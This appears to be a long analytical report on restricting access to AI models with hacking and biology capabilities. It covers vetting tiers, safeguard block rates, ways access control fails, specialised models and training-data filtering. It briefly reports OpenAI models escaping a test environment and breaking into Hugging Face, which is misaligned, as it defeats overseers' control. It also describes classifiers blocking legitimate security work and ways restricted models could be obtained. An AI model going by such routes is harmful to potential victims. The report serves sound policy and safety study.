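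Many security specialists thought the government had overreacted. Katie Moussouris, the chief executive of Luta Security, had seen a copy of Amazon's findings and said they involved prompts meant to support defensive work. People from Adobe, Nvidia and Zoom, among others, signed an open letter that called the ban dangerous. Alex Stamos, a security expert at Stanford University and former chief security officer of Facebook, said that if the administration wanted the United States to beat China, the ban was "about the dumbest thing they could possibly do". He had reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research and found no risks that other public models, including Chinese ones, didn't also pose, according to Winnipeg Free Press' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review*.

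Stamos has a commercial interest as chief product officer of an AI security company, but his argument about marginal risk is sound. Taking a model offline protects nobody from an ability that attackers can get elsewhere. Anthropic used the same reasoning in July in a draft scale for rating hacking jailbreaks, which gives the lowest rating to any jailbreak that adds nothing to the tools attackers already have. The argument applies to Amazon's finding about Fable, but it doesn't establish that Mythos 5 would have been safe to release to the public.

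On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. Fable, the weaker model, stayed offline for several more days. A government that fears misuse may well let a few known organisations use a powerful model before it lets the public use a weaker one, though this order looked perverse to critics.

OpenAI announced the same day that, at the administration's request, it would offer its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, only to about 20 customers the administration had approved. OpenAI did not name them. The company said that Sol was better at finding and fixing flaws than at carrying out attacks, but that it could pose unforeseen risks when combined with other tools. It also said that government control of access should not become the long-term norm. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, complained that the administration was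 choosing company by company who got the newest model, without any law, process or oversight, as AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026) reported.

The restrictions were brief. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. OpenAI had expected to release Sol more widely within weeks, and by 10 August it was running the model with ordinary safeguards and vetting only customers who wanted less restricted versions. The government completed its testing framework by early August, and Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* that participation remained voluntary.

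### OpenAI's Blue and Red, and three tiers for Claude

On 10 August, OpenAI reorganised Daybreak into two levels. Daybreak Blue takes away the filters that surround GPT-5.6 Sol and suits most defensive work. Daybreak Red offers GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version of Sol with further training in hacking tasks and in refusing fewer of them. In OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), the company compares how often its models complete advanced requests, such as ways to get around a login or gain greater control of a system:

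| Model and access | Advanced hacking requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard safeguards | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Removing the filters made almost no difference to these requests, because Sol's refusal training still stopped nearly all of them. OpenAI had to retrain the model to make it comply. Red users mainly gain this compliance, with a modest and uneven improvement in ability. The retrained model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, was better than Sol at turning known vulnerabilities into working exploits in one test, but worse in another that required both a flaw and a good written report.

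OpenAI used GPT-5.6-Cyber to find a serious flaw in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code, and Google fixed it. The model also found more than 400 vulnerabilities in the core of a popular operating system. In November, OpenAI released the model's successor, GPT-6 Cyber, first to a small number of approved customers because of concern that it could greatly strengthen attacks, according to Shao (2026), in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*.

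On 6 October, Anthropic merged Glasswing and its older verification programme into a new Cyber Verification Program with three tiers. All three include the Mythos models that only Glasswing members could use in April. The limits below come from Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, a page for applicants.

| Tier | Work it allows | Who may apply | Maximum users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
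| Defense Access | Responding to break-ins, analysing malware, confirming vulnerabilities | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Also authorised penetration testing and writing exploits | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Also authorised attacks on critical systems, such as power grids and flight systems | Organisations | 25 | None |

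Anthropic tested the first two tiers by having Claude Opus 5.5 attempt each of the ten multi-stage simulated attacks in CyScenarioBench five times. With the public safeguards, the classifiers blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt. Pogorelec (2026) reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude's cyber restrictions for verified defenders* that with Defense Access, the classifiers blocked 46 attempts and the other four succeeded. With Red Team Access, they blocked none, and the model completed 34, the same success rate as with no safeguards.

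Fifty attempts at ten tasks is a small test, but the jump from four successes to 34 is too large to be chance. The jump also means that anyone who wrongly obtained Red Team Access would have a model with practically no safeguards against being used for attacks of this kind. Vetting and monitoring therefore have to prevent the misuse that classifiers block among other users.

### From application to withdrawal

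An organisation applies once, through an administrator, and gives its legal name, address and registration number. Individuals need a physical identity document, such as a passport, and may have to take a live selfie. Every applicant describes the security work they do.

Anthropic's other requirements depend on the tier. Defense applicants must attest that they use multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at log-in, and that they replace their software access keys at least every seven days. Red Team applicants must also attest to background checks, devices under the organisation's control and limits on outgoing network traffic. A company's own red team must show that the company has a real security programme, for example with a recognised security certificate, and confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. Testing firms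 need an accreditation or other professional credential. Anthropic prefers evidence it can check independently, and a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough.

Applicants for Specialized Access must have permission to test critical systems and must explain what they can't do at the tier below. Anthropic reviews each applicant with the US government. Glasswing's existing members moved into this tier without needing new approval for the models they already used.

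Approval alone usually doesn't turn on access. On the larger business plans, an administrator has to assign the permission to a group of employees. Anthropic recommends giving the highest tier only to people whose work is still blocked at the tier below. If an organisation on Anthropic's developer platform exceeds its user limit, all its groups lose access until it is back within the limit.

Some activities stay forbidden for everyone, including extortion, mass destruction of data and attacks that cause physical damage. Programme members must normally let Anthropic retain their data so that it can look for misuse, and people review some of the automated warnings. Organisations that are already exempt from data retention for Anthropic's strongest models can use the programme internally without it, which leaves Anthropic less data to examine if something goes wrong. Anthropic plans a system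 that would let eligible organisations store the data on cloud servers they control.

Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at any time, at its "sole discretion", if it sees activity that breaks its policies. It can also remove anyone who serves outside customers without permission.

OpenAI's checks are similar, with identity verification, monitoring, legal attestations and limits on approved uses. Since September it has required individual members to log in with a hardware security key, a physical device that is much harder to steal remotely than a password.

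### What the public version blocks

Keeping hacking skills in a separate, restricted model would spare the public most of these blocks, but general models now have those skills too. GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra beat the hardest simulated network that the AI Security Institute had built for testing attacks (Kovacs, *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round*, 2026). OpenAI had earlier delayed Astra because the model reached what the company calls critical hacking ability (Axios, *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model*, 2026).

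Anthropic sorts hacking requests to Fable 5 into four groups. The classifiers are supposed to block prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware, which locks victims' files until they pay. They also block "high-risk dual use", which includes penetration testing and exploit writing. Anthropic said in July that it would keep blocking these requests until it could better limit access to people it trusted. The classifiers often allow "low-risk dual use", such as scanning publicly accessible systems, but still block a large fraction of it. They are meant to allow benign work such as debugging.

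Anthropic wants Fable to find vulnerabilities that other widely available models can also find, because the public benefits when someone fixes them. It tries to block Fable from finding complex ones that normally take a top expert to discover. Anthropic has to move this limit whenever a rival model improves, and the limit will matter less as open-weight models catch up.

The blocks cover a lot of legitimate work. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) acknowledges that the safeguards on its public models "block most cyber work". The blocks may also have become stricter. The July list counted malware analysis as harmless, but an October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* warned that the classifiers might interrupt it and advised people who do such work to apply for verification. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the company deliberately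 chose a wider safety margin for Opus 5.5, released in September, while it worked to reduce false positives.

Graham Helton, who does red-team work, described running into the blocks in *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content* (April 2026). AppSec Santa wanted to discuss a worm (a program that spreads by itself) that was targeting Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, but Claude Code refused.

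*Anthropic Cyber Verification Program* (van de Meer, September 2026) describes a programming session in which the safeguards stopped Opus 5.5 partway through an answer and an older model, Opus 4.8, took over. The classifiers examine everything the model reads, including files and search results, so a user can trigger them without typing anything about hacking. Van de Meer applied for verification and was cleared, so the consequences of this false alarm were an interruption and some paperwork.

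Other users had no such remedy. A developer of security software complained in a forum thread, *Cyber blocks*, that Opus 4.8 had become almost unusable through Cursor, a programming tool made by another company. On its application form, Anthropic referred the developer to Cursor, which replied that it was working on verification and would offer it to large business customers first. According to the notice that van de Meer received, the safeguards sometimes also flag the work of programmers who have nothing to do with security. The programme for security professionals isn't meant for them, but they can rephrase the request or accept an answer from a weaker model.

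### How access control fails without a jailbreak

An attacker doesn't need a jailbreak if they can use someone else's account that already has the necessary permission. CyberScoop (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had seen a marked rise since September in attacks by people using AI agents. These attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to commercial ones. The centre considered the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent than earlier attacks but not new in kind, and said good security practice would have prevented nearly all of those it had seen.

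A resold account with Red Team Access would lack the public filters that ordinary accounts have, so it would presumably sell for more. Hardware keys and short-lived access keys make such accounts harder to pass around, and from 15 December Anthropic will stop accepting long-lived keys at the Defense tier as well. But the Defense tier has no default limit on users, and an approved organisation can add people without applying again. On Anthropic's Team plan, a business subscription, every user gets access automatically. In effect, Anthropic vets the organisation and relies on it to choose the people. The Red Team tier is stricter and admits only members of the team named in the application.

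A check that requires a passport and a live photograph is harder to pass with a false identity than a simple form is. Anthropic can look up a company's registration number or accreditation, but it relies on the company's own word for background checks and many other security controls. Even perfect documents only show who someone is and what they have done before. A qualified tester who decides to break into a stranger's network would pass every check, and Anthropic would have to catch the misuse through monitoring.

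People can also gain access to a restricted model through the developer's partners. In August, Anthropic gave more defenders access to Mythos 5's hacking skills through security companies' products, according to ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026). OpenAI's partners include Accenture, IBM, CrowdStrike and Cloudflare, which together have many employees and customers. A careless partner could expose a restricted model to people its developer has not vetted.

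Both companies try to prevent this by not giving customers direct access to the model. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) says that access stays with the approved partner. Anthropic requires separate approval for each service. A partner's staff may use Claude to produce a report for a customer, and a partner may apply to sell a defensive product whose users can't direct the model or see its raw output. Anthropic does not yet accept applications for products that let customers write their own prompts.

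Someone who stole a model's weights could bypass all of these measures. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case of such theft, but the consequences could be severe. When Anthropic tested Opus 5.5 as an agent without its production safeguards, the model refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison. A thief who took GPT-5.6-Cyber would get a model that OpenAI had already trained to refuse fewer requests.

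Verifying a user's identity does not prevent an honest user's AI agent from doing something that nobody authorised. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. GPT-5.6-Cyber was not involved, but OpenAI acknowledges that models with reduced safeguards carry extra risk of both misuse and misalignment, meaning that they may act against their users' intentions. It encourages Daybreak customers to use a mode that reviews risky actions before the agent takes them, and advises them to run agents away from the open internet. OpenAI also trained GPT-5.6-Cyber's successor to stay within the limits a researcher sets, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Cyber*.

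### Who gets left out

Anthropic's lowest tier is fairly open. Regional hospitals, municipal utilities and volunteers who maintain open-source software can apply. When the tier opened, Pogorelec reported that individual researchers needed a record of reporting vulnerabilities. That requirement would have excluded many students and newcomers, but the current rules don't list it.

The next tier is much harder for small operators to reach. Independent researchers can't apply, however good they are. A small testing firm without an accreditation or similar credential must have been registered for at least a year, employ two testers with recognised certificates and provide evidence of recent work. These rules make sense as a defence against front companies, which are easy to set up, but they also protect established firms' business, because new firms and people working alone can't use the same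 tools.

Foreign applicants cannot be sure of getting or keeping access, whatever certificates they hold. Anthropic does not exclude them as a group, but under the October version of its rules it considers an organisation's legal environment and the risk that someone could divert the technology or compel the organisation to share access. An honest firm might therefore be rejected because its government can demand access. Anthropic is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. At the highest tier, the US government takes part in the decision, even when the applicant protects another country's power grid. Anthropic says it is working with the government to admit more organisations, including some abroad, but foreign users can lose access suddenly, as the June order showed.

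The companies mainly respond by giving people the results of restricted models rather than access to the models. In *Introducing the Anthropic Cyber Mission*, Anthropic (2026) offered open-source projects free, regular scans by its strongest models. It also promised on-site engineers and other help to defenders of critical infrastructure such as power grids and water systems. An earlier fund provides $35 million in credits for using Claude to improve open-source software and infrastructure security. A small business can also hire one of the approved partners.

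This help may be enough for a volunteer who wants to know whether a program has flaws. It is less useful to an independent researcher who wants to investigate their own idea, because someone else chooses what the model examines. Partners also charge, and free scans add to the backlog of repairs unless someone has time to fix the flaws they find.

Applicants whom Anthropic turns down can apply again after seven days, preferably with stronger evidence. The rules don't mention an appeal to anyone outside the company. Shevlane suggested that governments or independent bodies could set such rules instead of companies. In June a government set such rules, and critics complained that it also had no clear process.

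## Building a model for one field: finance, regulation and the life sciences

Vetting users would matter less if a model had no dangerous skills, which a developer can try to achieve by specialising the model in one field. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) suggest in *On the creation of narrow AI* that specialised models may have fewer dangerous abilities than general ones and may be easier for people to understand and verify. Developers of specialised models also claim that these models make fewer mistakes in their own field, but accuracy needs to be tested separately from safety.

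### BloombergGPT: half finance, half everything else

Bloomberg, the financial data company, announced a language model for finance in March 2023. *BloombergGPT* (Wu, İrsoy and colleagues, 2023) describes a model with 50 billion parameters and a corpus of more than 700 billion tokens. About 51% of the corpus came from Bloomberg's collection of financial documents, mostly web pages, with some news, company filings and press releases. The other 49% was general text, including Wikipedia, books, computer code and scientific papers.

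Earlier developers had either trained a model only on one field's text or adapted a very large general model. Bloomberg mixed financial and general text because most of its tasks were financial but some were not. Wu and colleagues also expected varied text to help the model handle new subjects.

BloombergGPT's training data covered fields other than finance. It included about 21 billion tokens from PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical papers, but only about 14 billion from company filings. It also included about 23 billion tokens of code. Wu and colleagues report that the model did as well as or better than comparable models on general tests. This was good for Bloomberg, but it means that training for finance did little to limit what the model could do.

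Bloomberg did not release BloombergGPT. *FinGPT* (2023), a proposal for open financial models, criticizes the lack of public access to the model and its data. Outsiders who wanted to misuse the model would have had to get access to it before any gaps in its knowledge could limit them.

Wu and colleagues compared BloombergGPT with three general models on five public tests. The scores below are out of 100.

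| Task | BloombergGPT (50 billion parameters) | BLOOM (176 billion) | OPT (66 billion) | GPT-NeoX (20 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering questions about earnings reports | 43.41 | 36.31 | 27.88 | 30.06 |
| Judging sentiment towards a particular subject | 75.07 | 53.12 | 51.60 | 50.59 |
| Judging sentiment in financial news | 51.07 | 50.25 | 48.67 | 44.64 |
| Classifying headlines about gold | 82.20 | 76.51 | 79.41 | 73.22 |
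| Finding names in financial agreements | 60.82 | 55.56 | 57.49 | 60.98 |

BloombergGPT came first on four of the five tasks and a close second on the fifth, although one of the models it was compared with, BLOOM, was more than three times its size. Its lead over the next-best model ranged from less than one point to almost 22.

The lead was larger on Bloomberg's own tests of sentiment, where BloombergGPT averaged 62.47 and the best general model 35.76. Financial sentiment has its own conventions, so news that a company will cut 10,000 jobs may sound bad but please investors. Still, lack of financial knowledge probably doesn't explain the whole gap. On one of these tests, with only three possible answers, no general model scored above 21. Random guessing would probably have done better, so the general models may have misunderstood the task. Wu and colleagues also acknowledge that BloombergGPT's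 training data probably included many of the test documents, though without the correct labels.

Another pair of tests shows more clearly what specialised knowledge adds. BLOOM did slightly better than BloombergGPT when the models only had to find names in Bloomberg's documents. But when they also had to give each company's stock-market symbol, BloombergGPT's average score was 64.83 and BLOOM's was 45.43.

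These comparisons cover general models only up to early 2023. Wu and colleagues could not include LLaMA, a general model of similar size that came out while they were writing. *FinGPT* estimates that training BloombergGPT cost $2.67 million, and warns that such a model quickly goes out of date as markets change. A company that builds its own model has to pay again to keep it current, while other developers keep improving general models.

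In 2025, Michaud and colleagues wrote that the most competent AI systems in any field were general ones. This is a broad judgement, not a result from repeating Bloomberg's tests, but it fits what developers were doing. By then, most developers made specialised models by fine-tuning a general one, which saves money but means the specialised model starts with a wide range of skills.

### A small classifier for financial rules

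Specialised models can still do very well on narrow tasks. In *Transforming AI from Generalist Tools to Specialised Teammates*, a white paper on the website of Cambridge's business school, Ashton-Lelliott and Wardrop compared a small model from RegGenome with several large general ones. The models had to sort regulatory documents into categories and then subcategories, as compliance staff do.

On rules against money laundering, the small model beat Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best general model available through a provider, by 16 percentage points (38% in relative terms), which implies scores of about 58% and 42%. On cryptocurrency rules, it led the general models by 21 points (72%), which implies about 50% and 29%. The small model was clearly better, but it still made too many mistakes to be used without human review.

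It also cost 1/80th as much to run and used an estimated 1/200th of the energy. The leading general models gave different answers to identical questions up to 100 times as often. Much of this advantage probably comes from the model's small size and the way the researchers ran it, not from its narrow training. Any small model is cheap to run, and a company that runs a general model on its own computers can turn off the random choices that make answers vary.

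Small improvements add up when a task has several steps. If a document passes through three steps that are each right 80% of the time, and the errors are independent, the whole process is right for 51% of documents. Raising each step to 90% raises the total to 73%. Ashton-Lelliott and Wardrop tested a three-step process in which a general model extracted information and their specialist model made the decisions before and after that step. It processed 64% more money-laundering documents correctly than a process built on the best general model from a provider, and 112% more cryptocurrency documents. They estimate that the specialist model cut human review time by about 40% compared with labelling everything by hand.

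The researchers tested their own model on the kind of work they had trained it to do. In a harder test, which used sets of categories completely new to the model, a version trained on several other sets scored 0.38 out of 1, compared with 0.31 for Mistral 3 Instruct, an untuned general model. The extra training helped, but a company whose categories change would still need new examples and further training to get good results.

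### Fixed answers and open-ended work

A classifier of this kind is hard to misuse if it can return only the names of regulatory categories. Nobody can use it to get instructions for a weapon, whatever the model learned in training. An operator could restrict a general model in the same way, with a few lines of code that reject any answer not on a fixed list. This is far more reliable than telling a car dealer's chatbot to discuss only cars, because the code doesn't have to interpret the user's request.

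The protection disappears if someone gets the weights and runs the model without that software. If the classifier began as a general model, it may still be able to write about other subjects. The general model that extracts information in the three-step process also keeps all its abilities, so the company has to control access to it.

Open-ended work doesn't allow such a simple limit, because nobody can list in advance every acceptable answer to a question about an earnings report, let alone every useful plan for an experiment. To make an open-ended model safe by keeping it narrow, the developer has to make sure it lacks the unwanted skills. Michaud and colleagues investigated two obstacles to this.

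### Why a narrow skill may need broad training

The first obstacle is that a model may need to learn easier skills before it can learn a harder one. Michaud and colleagues studied this by training small neural networks on an artificial task.

Each network received four control bits followed by 64 task bits. Each control bit was linked to its own group of four task bits. When one control bit was on, the network had to output the parity of that bit's group, meaning whether the group contained an odd or even number of ones. When all four were on, it had to output the parity of all 16 bits in the four groups together. The network had to learn from examples which task bits belonged to which group.

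The researchers trained 40 networks on the 16-bit task alone, and none learned it within two billion examples. They trained 40 more on an equal mixture of the 16-bit task and the four easier ones, and 27 of those learned the 16-bit task, usually within 200 million examples.

The 16-bit task is so hard because there are about 490 trillion ways to choose 16 bits out of 64, and a network that has found 15 of the correct bits still does no better than chance, since the last bit can reverse the answer. Networks don't try the combinations one by one, but they need some sign that they are getting closer. The easier tasks provide it, since there are only 635,376 ways to choose four bits out of 64.

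Once the network can work out the four small parities, p₁ to p₄, the hard task becomes simple:

answer = (p₁ + p₂ + p₃ + p₄) mod 2

Here "mod 2" means the remainder after dividing by two. Michaud and colleagues think the network's first layer computes the small parities and the second combines them. In support of this, they found that networks with only one such layer learned the hard task less often, in 19 of 40 cases, and much more slowly.

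If useful real-world skills depend on each other in this way, a developer who wants a model with only one advanced skill may have to teach it many others first. A model that plans drug experiments might need to learn chemistry, statistics, programming and how to read scientific papers, and it would then no longer be very narrow.

How often this happens is unclear. Michaud and colleagues call their task "fairly contrived" and point out that self-driving cars don't need to learn from a broad range of text. The experiment shows that broad training can be necessary and gives a plausible reason why general models do so well at specialised work. But it doesn't show that a developer needs a general language model to sort documents or predict a molecule's properties.

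### Why a skill is hard to cut out

A developer could also train a model broadly and then remove everything except the skill the developer needs. One way to do this is pruning, which deletes parts of a trained network, such as individual neurons (its processing units). Isolating a skill this way would be easy if every skill had its own neurons.

Michaud and colleagues tested pruning on networks that had learned two hard tasks, each made up of three easier ones. They measured how much deleting each neuron affected the first hard task, then removed the least important neurons. After they had deleted as many as they could without permanently losing the first task, they could often still recover some of the second with a little retraining. The result depended heavily on the network's random starting point. In some networks the two tasks were separate enough for pruning to remove the second, but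 in others they shared too many neurons.

The researchers got better results by first training the network further on the task they wanted to keep, with a penalty for using many neurons. The training then minimised

error on the wanted task + λ × (sum of the connection strengths of all neurons)

where the strength of a neuron's connections is the square root of the sum of their squared weights, and λ sets the size of the penalty. A neuron that doesn't help with the wanted task only adds to the total, so training shrinks its connections towards zero. After this treatment, the researchers could not recover the unwanted task, however many or few neurons they deleted.

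They had less success finding separate skills in a real language model. They pruned Meta's 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 to make a smaller model for Python code. After some retraining on Python, it made no difference whether they had deleted the neurons that seemed least useful for Python or random ones, so their method evidently had not found a distinct set of Python neurons.

Pruning was still the most efficient way to get a small Python model. For the same amount of data, it beat both training from scratch and distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a larger one. This gives developers a financial reason to start from a general model even when they want a narrow one.

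Michaud and colleagues did not check what else the pruned Llama could do, so the Python results are evidence only about efficiency. A developer who wanted to prevent misuse would have to test separately for dangerous skills. The researchers also used a simple pruning method, and a better one might separate skills more cleanly.

It is an open question whether a general model's ability comes from many separate skills or from one unified way of thinking that it applies to everything. If the skills are separate, developers should eventually be able to copy the useful ones into a small model that does its job just as well. Otherwise, a narrow model may never match the general one.

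### GPT-Rosalind: more specialised and less restricted

OpenAI's specialised model for biology shows that narrow training may have little to do with safety. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (April 2026) presented a "purpose-built model" for biology, drug discovery and turning research into treatments. Early customers included the drug companies Amgen and Moderna.

OpenAI released the next version, GPT-Rosalind-5.5, in June. The company made it by further training GPT-5.5, its general model, on life-sciences data, according to the *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026). Outside biology, it is about as capable as GPT-5.5, so the specialised model has at least as much knowledge as the general one.

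OpenAI also trained GPT-Rosalind-5.5 not to refuse sophisticated questions about biology. The model should still refuse openly malicious requests when an answer would give real help with a biological weapon. But skilled attackers are unlikely to announce what they are doing, and many steps towards a weapon look like ordinary research.

The first GPT-Rosalind beat the general GPT-5.4 on six of 11 kinds of research task in a public test called LABBench2. It improved most at designing the DNA and enzymes for cloning experiments. OpenAI and Dyno Therapeutics, a gene-therapy company, also tested the model on unpublished RNA sequences. Its best attempt out of ten ranked above 95% of human experts at predicting what sequences do, and above about 84% at writing new ones. The comparison used 57 past scores from experts. Taking the best of ten attempts favours the model, because a scientist would need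 a way to tell which attempt was best.

GPT-Rosalind-5.5 scored a few points higher than GPT-5.5 on each of four tests of useful work. It scored 63.2% on a test about real laboratory procedures, compared with 55.8% for GPT-5.5, and 63.4% on a broad set of research tasks, compared with 58.8%. The gains were smaller in medicinal chemistry, from 25.1% to 27.5%, and in genomics, from 20.4% to 21.6%, though the specialised model used 31% fewer tokens on the genomics test.

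OpenAI also tested for skills that could help someone cause harm. GPT-5.5 Pro, in the last column, is a version of the general model that uses roughly ten times as much computation to answer.

| Test | GPT-Rosalind-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing errors in published laboratory procedures | 36.4% | 37.3% | 36.73% |
| Fixing errors in unpublished procedures | 53.31% | 44.1% | 49.58% |
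| Practical knowledge relevant to biological threats | 81.1% | 78.3% | 81.67% |
| Solving problems in virology experiments | 51.2% | 53.7% | 55.34% |
| Identifying which proteins bind to a target | 3.13% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Designing DNA that attracts certain proteins | 13.64% | 13.82% | 16.5% |

OpenAI states that GPT-Rosalind-5.5 matched or beat GPT-5.5 on every test except virology, but the printed figures also show it slightly behind on two others. On one of these, a set of 108 questions about published procedures, the difference is about one question.

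The specialised model's clearest lead was on unpublished procedures, where the test depends on hands-on experience that scientists rarely write down. It led by nine points, or about 14 of the 156 questions. Such knowledge is useful to a laboratory that can't get an experiment to work, and it would be just as useful to an attacker with the same problem. On protein binding and DNA design, all three models were far below the levels OpenAI had set as a cause for concern.

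OpenAI had not trained GPT-Rosalind-5.5 specifically on virology or the creation of biological threats, which may explain why it did no better at virology. The general model with more computing power beat it on four of the six tests. On this evidence, GPT-Rosalind-5.5 is only slightly more knowledgeable than the models OpenAI offers more widely. The more important difference is that it refuses fewer requests, as with the version of GPT-5.6 that OpenAI retrained for hacking.

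### Vetting in place of filters

OpenAI rated GPT-Rosalind-5.5 "High" for biological and chemical capability, the same level as GPT-5.5 and one below "Critical". Only approved organisations may use it, because some of its abilities are dual use. Automated monitors on OpenAI's widely available flagship models can block a dangerous answer as the model writes it. OpenAI did not put these monitors on GPT-Rosalind-5.5 and relies mainly on vetting the organisations that use it.

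An organisation must show that it does legitimate research with a clear public benefit. OpenAI's *Request access*, the application page for the research preview, also asks for controls against misuse by insiders, a procedure for reporting misconduct and a named person responsible for safety. The organisation may give access only to people with an approved need, and must withdraw it promptly when that need ends. The person applying must pass a government ID check.

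After approving an organisation, OpenAI uses automated classifiers, account information and, in some cases, specialist reviewers to look for signs of misuse. It can restrict or withdraw access. But such monitoring may detect a dangerous answer only after someone has read it, and closing the account doesn't take the information back. OpenAI also depends on each organisation to choose trustworthy users, as with the hacking programmes. A scientist at an approved institute who decided to misuse the model would meet fewer obstacles than a member of the public using GPT-5.5.

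There is a good case for accepting this risk, because people who work on defences against disease often have to ask about dangerous organisms, and a cautious model may refuse to answer. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* describes a programme that sponsors access for developers of such defences. One of the first participants, Fourth Eon Biosecurity, screens synthetic DNA orders for dangerous sequences. OpenAI also extended access to the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which works on vaccines, including for an Ebola outbreak then under way. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory planned to use GPT-Rosalind to screen altered enzymes for treatments and to study emerging biological threats.

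Access has become much broader since the launch. OpenAI first admitted only qualified business customers in the United States. In June it opened the model to eligible organisations worldwide, and *Introducing new capabilities to GPT‑Rosalind* announced a workspace for those without a large business account. The model left its research preview in September. In October, OpenAI's *Bringing GPT-Rosalind to academic research labs* announced sponsored access for eligible university laboratories. These changes help smaller institutions, but a scientist working alone still has no organisation to apply through. Anyone can use OpenAI's free research plugins with its general models, but this provides only the databases and tools, not the more permissive answers.

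OpenAI has also had to test for more dangerous skills as the models improve. The *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), published on 30 October, covers a test on how coronaviruses enter cells that was not used for the June version.

General models are acquiring skills that once seemed to need a specialised system. In November, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reported that general GPT-6 models had designed proteins, and that laboratory tests found evidence of binding across five targets. Restricting OpenAI's biology model will achieve less if its public models can do the same work, so those still need filters.

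### When narrow training prevents misuse

A specialised model has little potential for misuse if its task is harmless and it can do almost nothing else. For example, Michaud and colleagues trained small networks from scratch to recognise handwritten even digits. Someone who stole such a network and removed every restriction on its use could still only use it to read digits. No form of access control protects as well against misuse once a model has been stolen.

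Few commercially valuable language models are so limited. BloombergGPT did mostly harmless work, but it was trained on biomedical papers and computer code as well as financial news. Even its financial skills could have helped a fraudster write a convincing market report. A developer who wants to claim that a specialised model is safe should therefore test what it can do outside its field and how easily someone could train it to do more.

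Michaud and colleagues' parity experiment suggests that teaching a model a dangerous skill might be difficult in some cases. If the skill depends on many simpler ones, an attacker who starts with a model that has none of them would have to teach those first. A model fine-tuned from a general one lacks this protection, because it has probably already learned most of the simpler skills.

Training a model from scratch on biology alone would not be enough to prevent misuse either. The model would be useless for writing malware or forging a contract, but it could still help someone start an outbreak. The developer would also have to leave the most dangerous parts of biology out of the training data and hope that the rest was still enough for medical research.

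## Removing weapons-related biology from training data

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested whether removing text about certain dual-use biology from the training data of general language models would keep the models ignorant of it once anyone could download and retrain them. Several large developers had said they filtered harmful material out of their training data, but none had published exactly what they removed or how well it worked.

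The researchers, from the nonprofit group EleutherAI, the AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, trained several models from scratch. Each had 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on 550 billion tokens. They trained one model on the unfiltered corpus and the others on filtered versions. Nearly everything else was the same, so any difference in the models' knowledge should come from the filtering.

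### A keyword list, then a classifier

The corpus contained roughly half a billion documents, far too many for people to read. O'Brien and colleagues therefore began with a keyword list, which takes very little compute to check. They built the list from 24,453 research papers on subjects related to biological threats. A language model picked out technical terms from these papers, and the researchers dropped those that were also common in general biology, leaving 6,178 terms.

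Documents with fewer than two of these terms stayed in the corpus. The others went to a classifier trained on about 198,000 labelled documents. It estimated the probability that each document contained the unwanted knowledge, and the filter removed any document with an estimate above about 1%.

A developer can also skip the classifier and remove everything the list flags. In tests, the list missed about 2% of the relevant documents, and around half of the documents it flagged were harmless. The harmless share was probably higher on the real corpus, where relevant documents are much rarer. The list flagged 8.42% of documents in the main stage of training, while the two-stage filter would have removed 0.94% with the classifier's threshold set at 50%. If the classifier was roughly right at that setting, using the list alone removed about eight harmless documents for every relevant one.

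The models first learned from 500 billion tokens of web text, then from 50 billion tokens with more science and more practice at answering questions. The two main filtered models differed only in this last stage:

| Version | Filter in the main stage | Documents removed | Filter in the last stage | Documents removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong filter | Keyword list | 8.42% | Keyword list | 9.36% |
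| Weak filter | Keyword list | 8.42% | List, then classifier | 4.96% |

For the weak filter, the researchers replaced the removed documents with others that the list had flagged but the classifier had approved, so that the model would still train on about as much science.

Building the two-stage filter and running it on the whole corpus took 0.83% as much computation as training one model. The run used a larger share of chip time, roughly a fifth of what training needed, because it occupied 80 chips for about a day and a half. But a developer has to filter a corpus only once, and filtering the same corpus for a larger model takes no more work.

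Labels are harder to get. O'Brien and colleagues could start from papers that experts had already sorted, but a developer who wanted to remove another subject might have no such collection. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), a paper on an alternative method, calls getting good labels at scale a critical challenge for filtering.

### A test that rewards guessing

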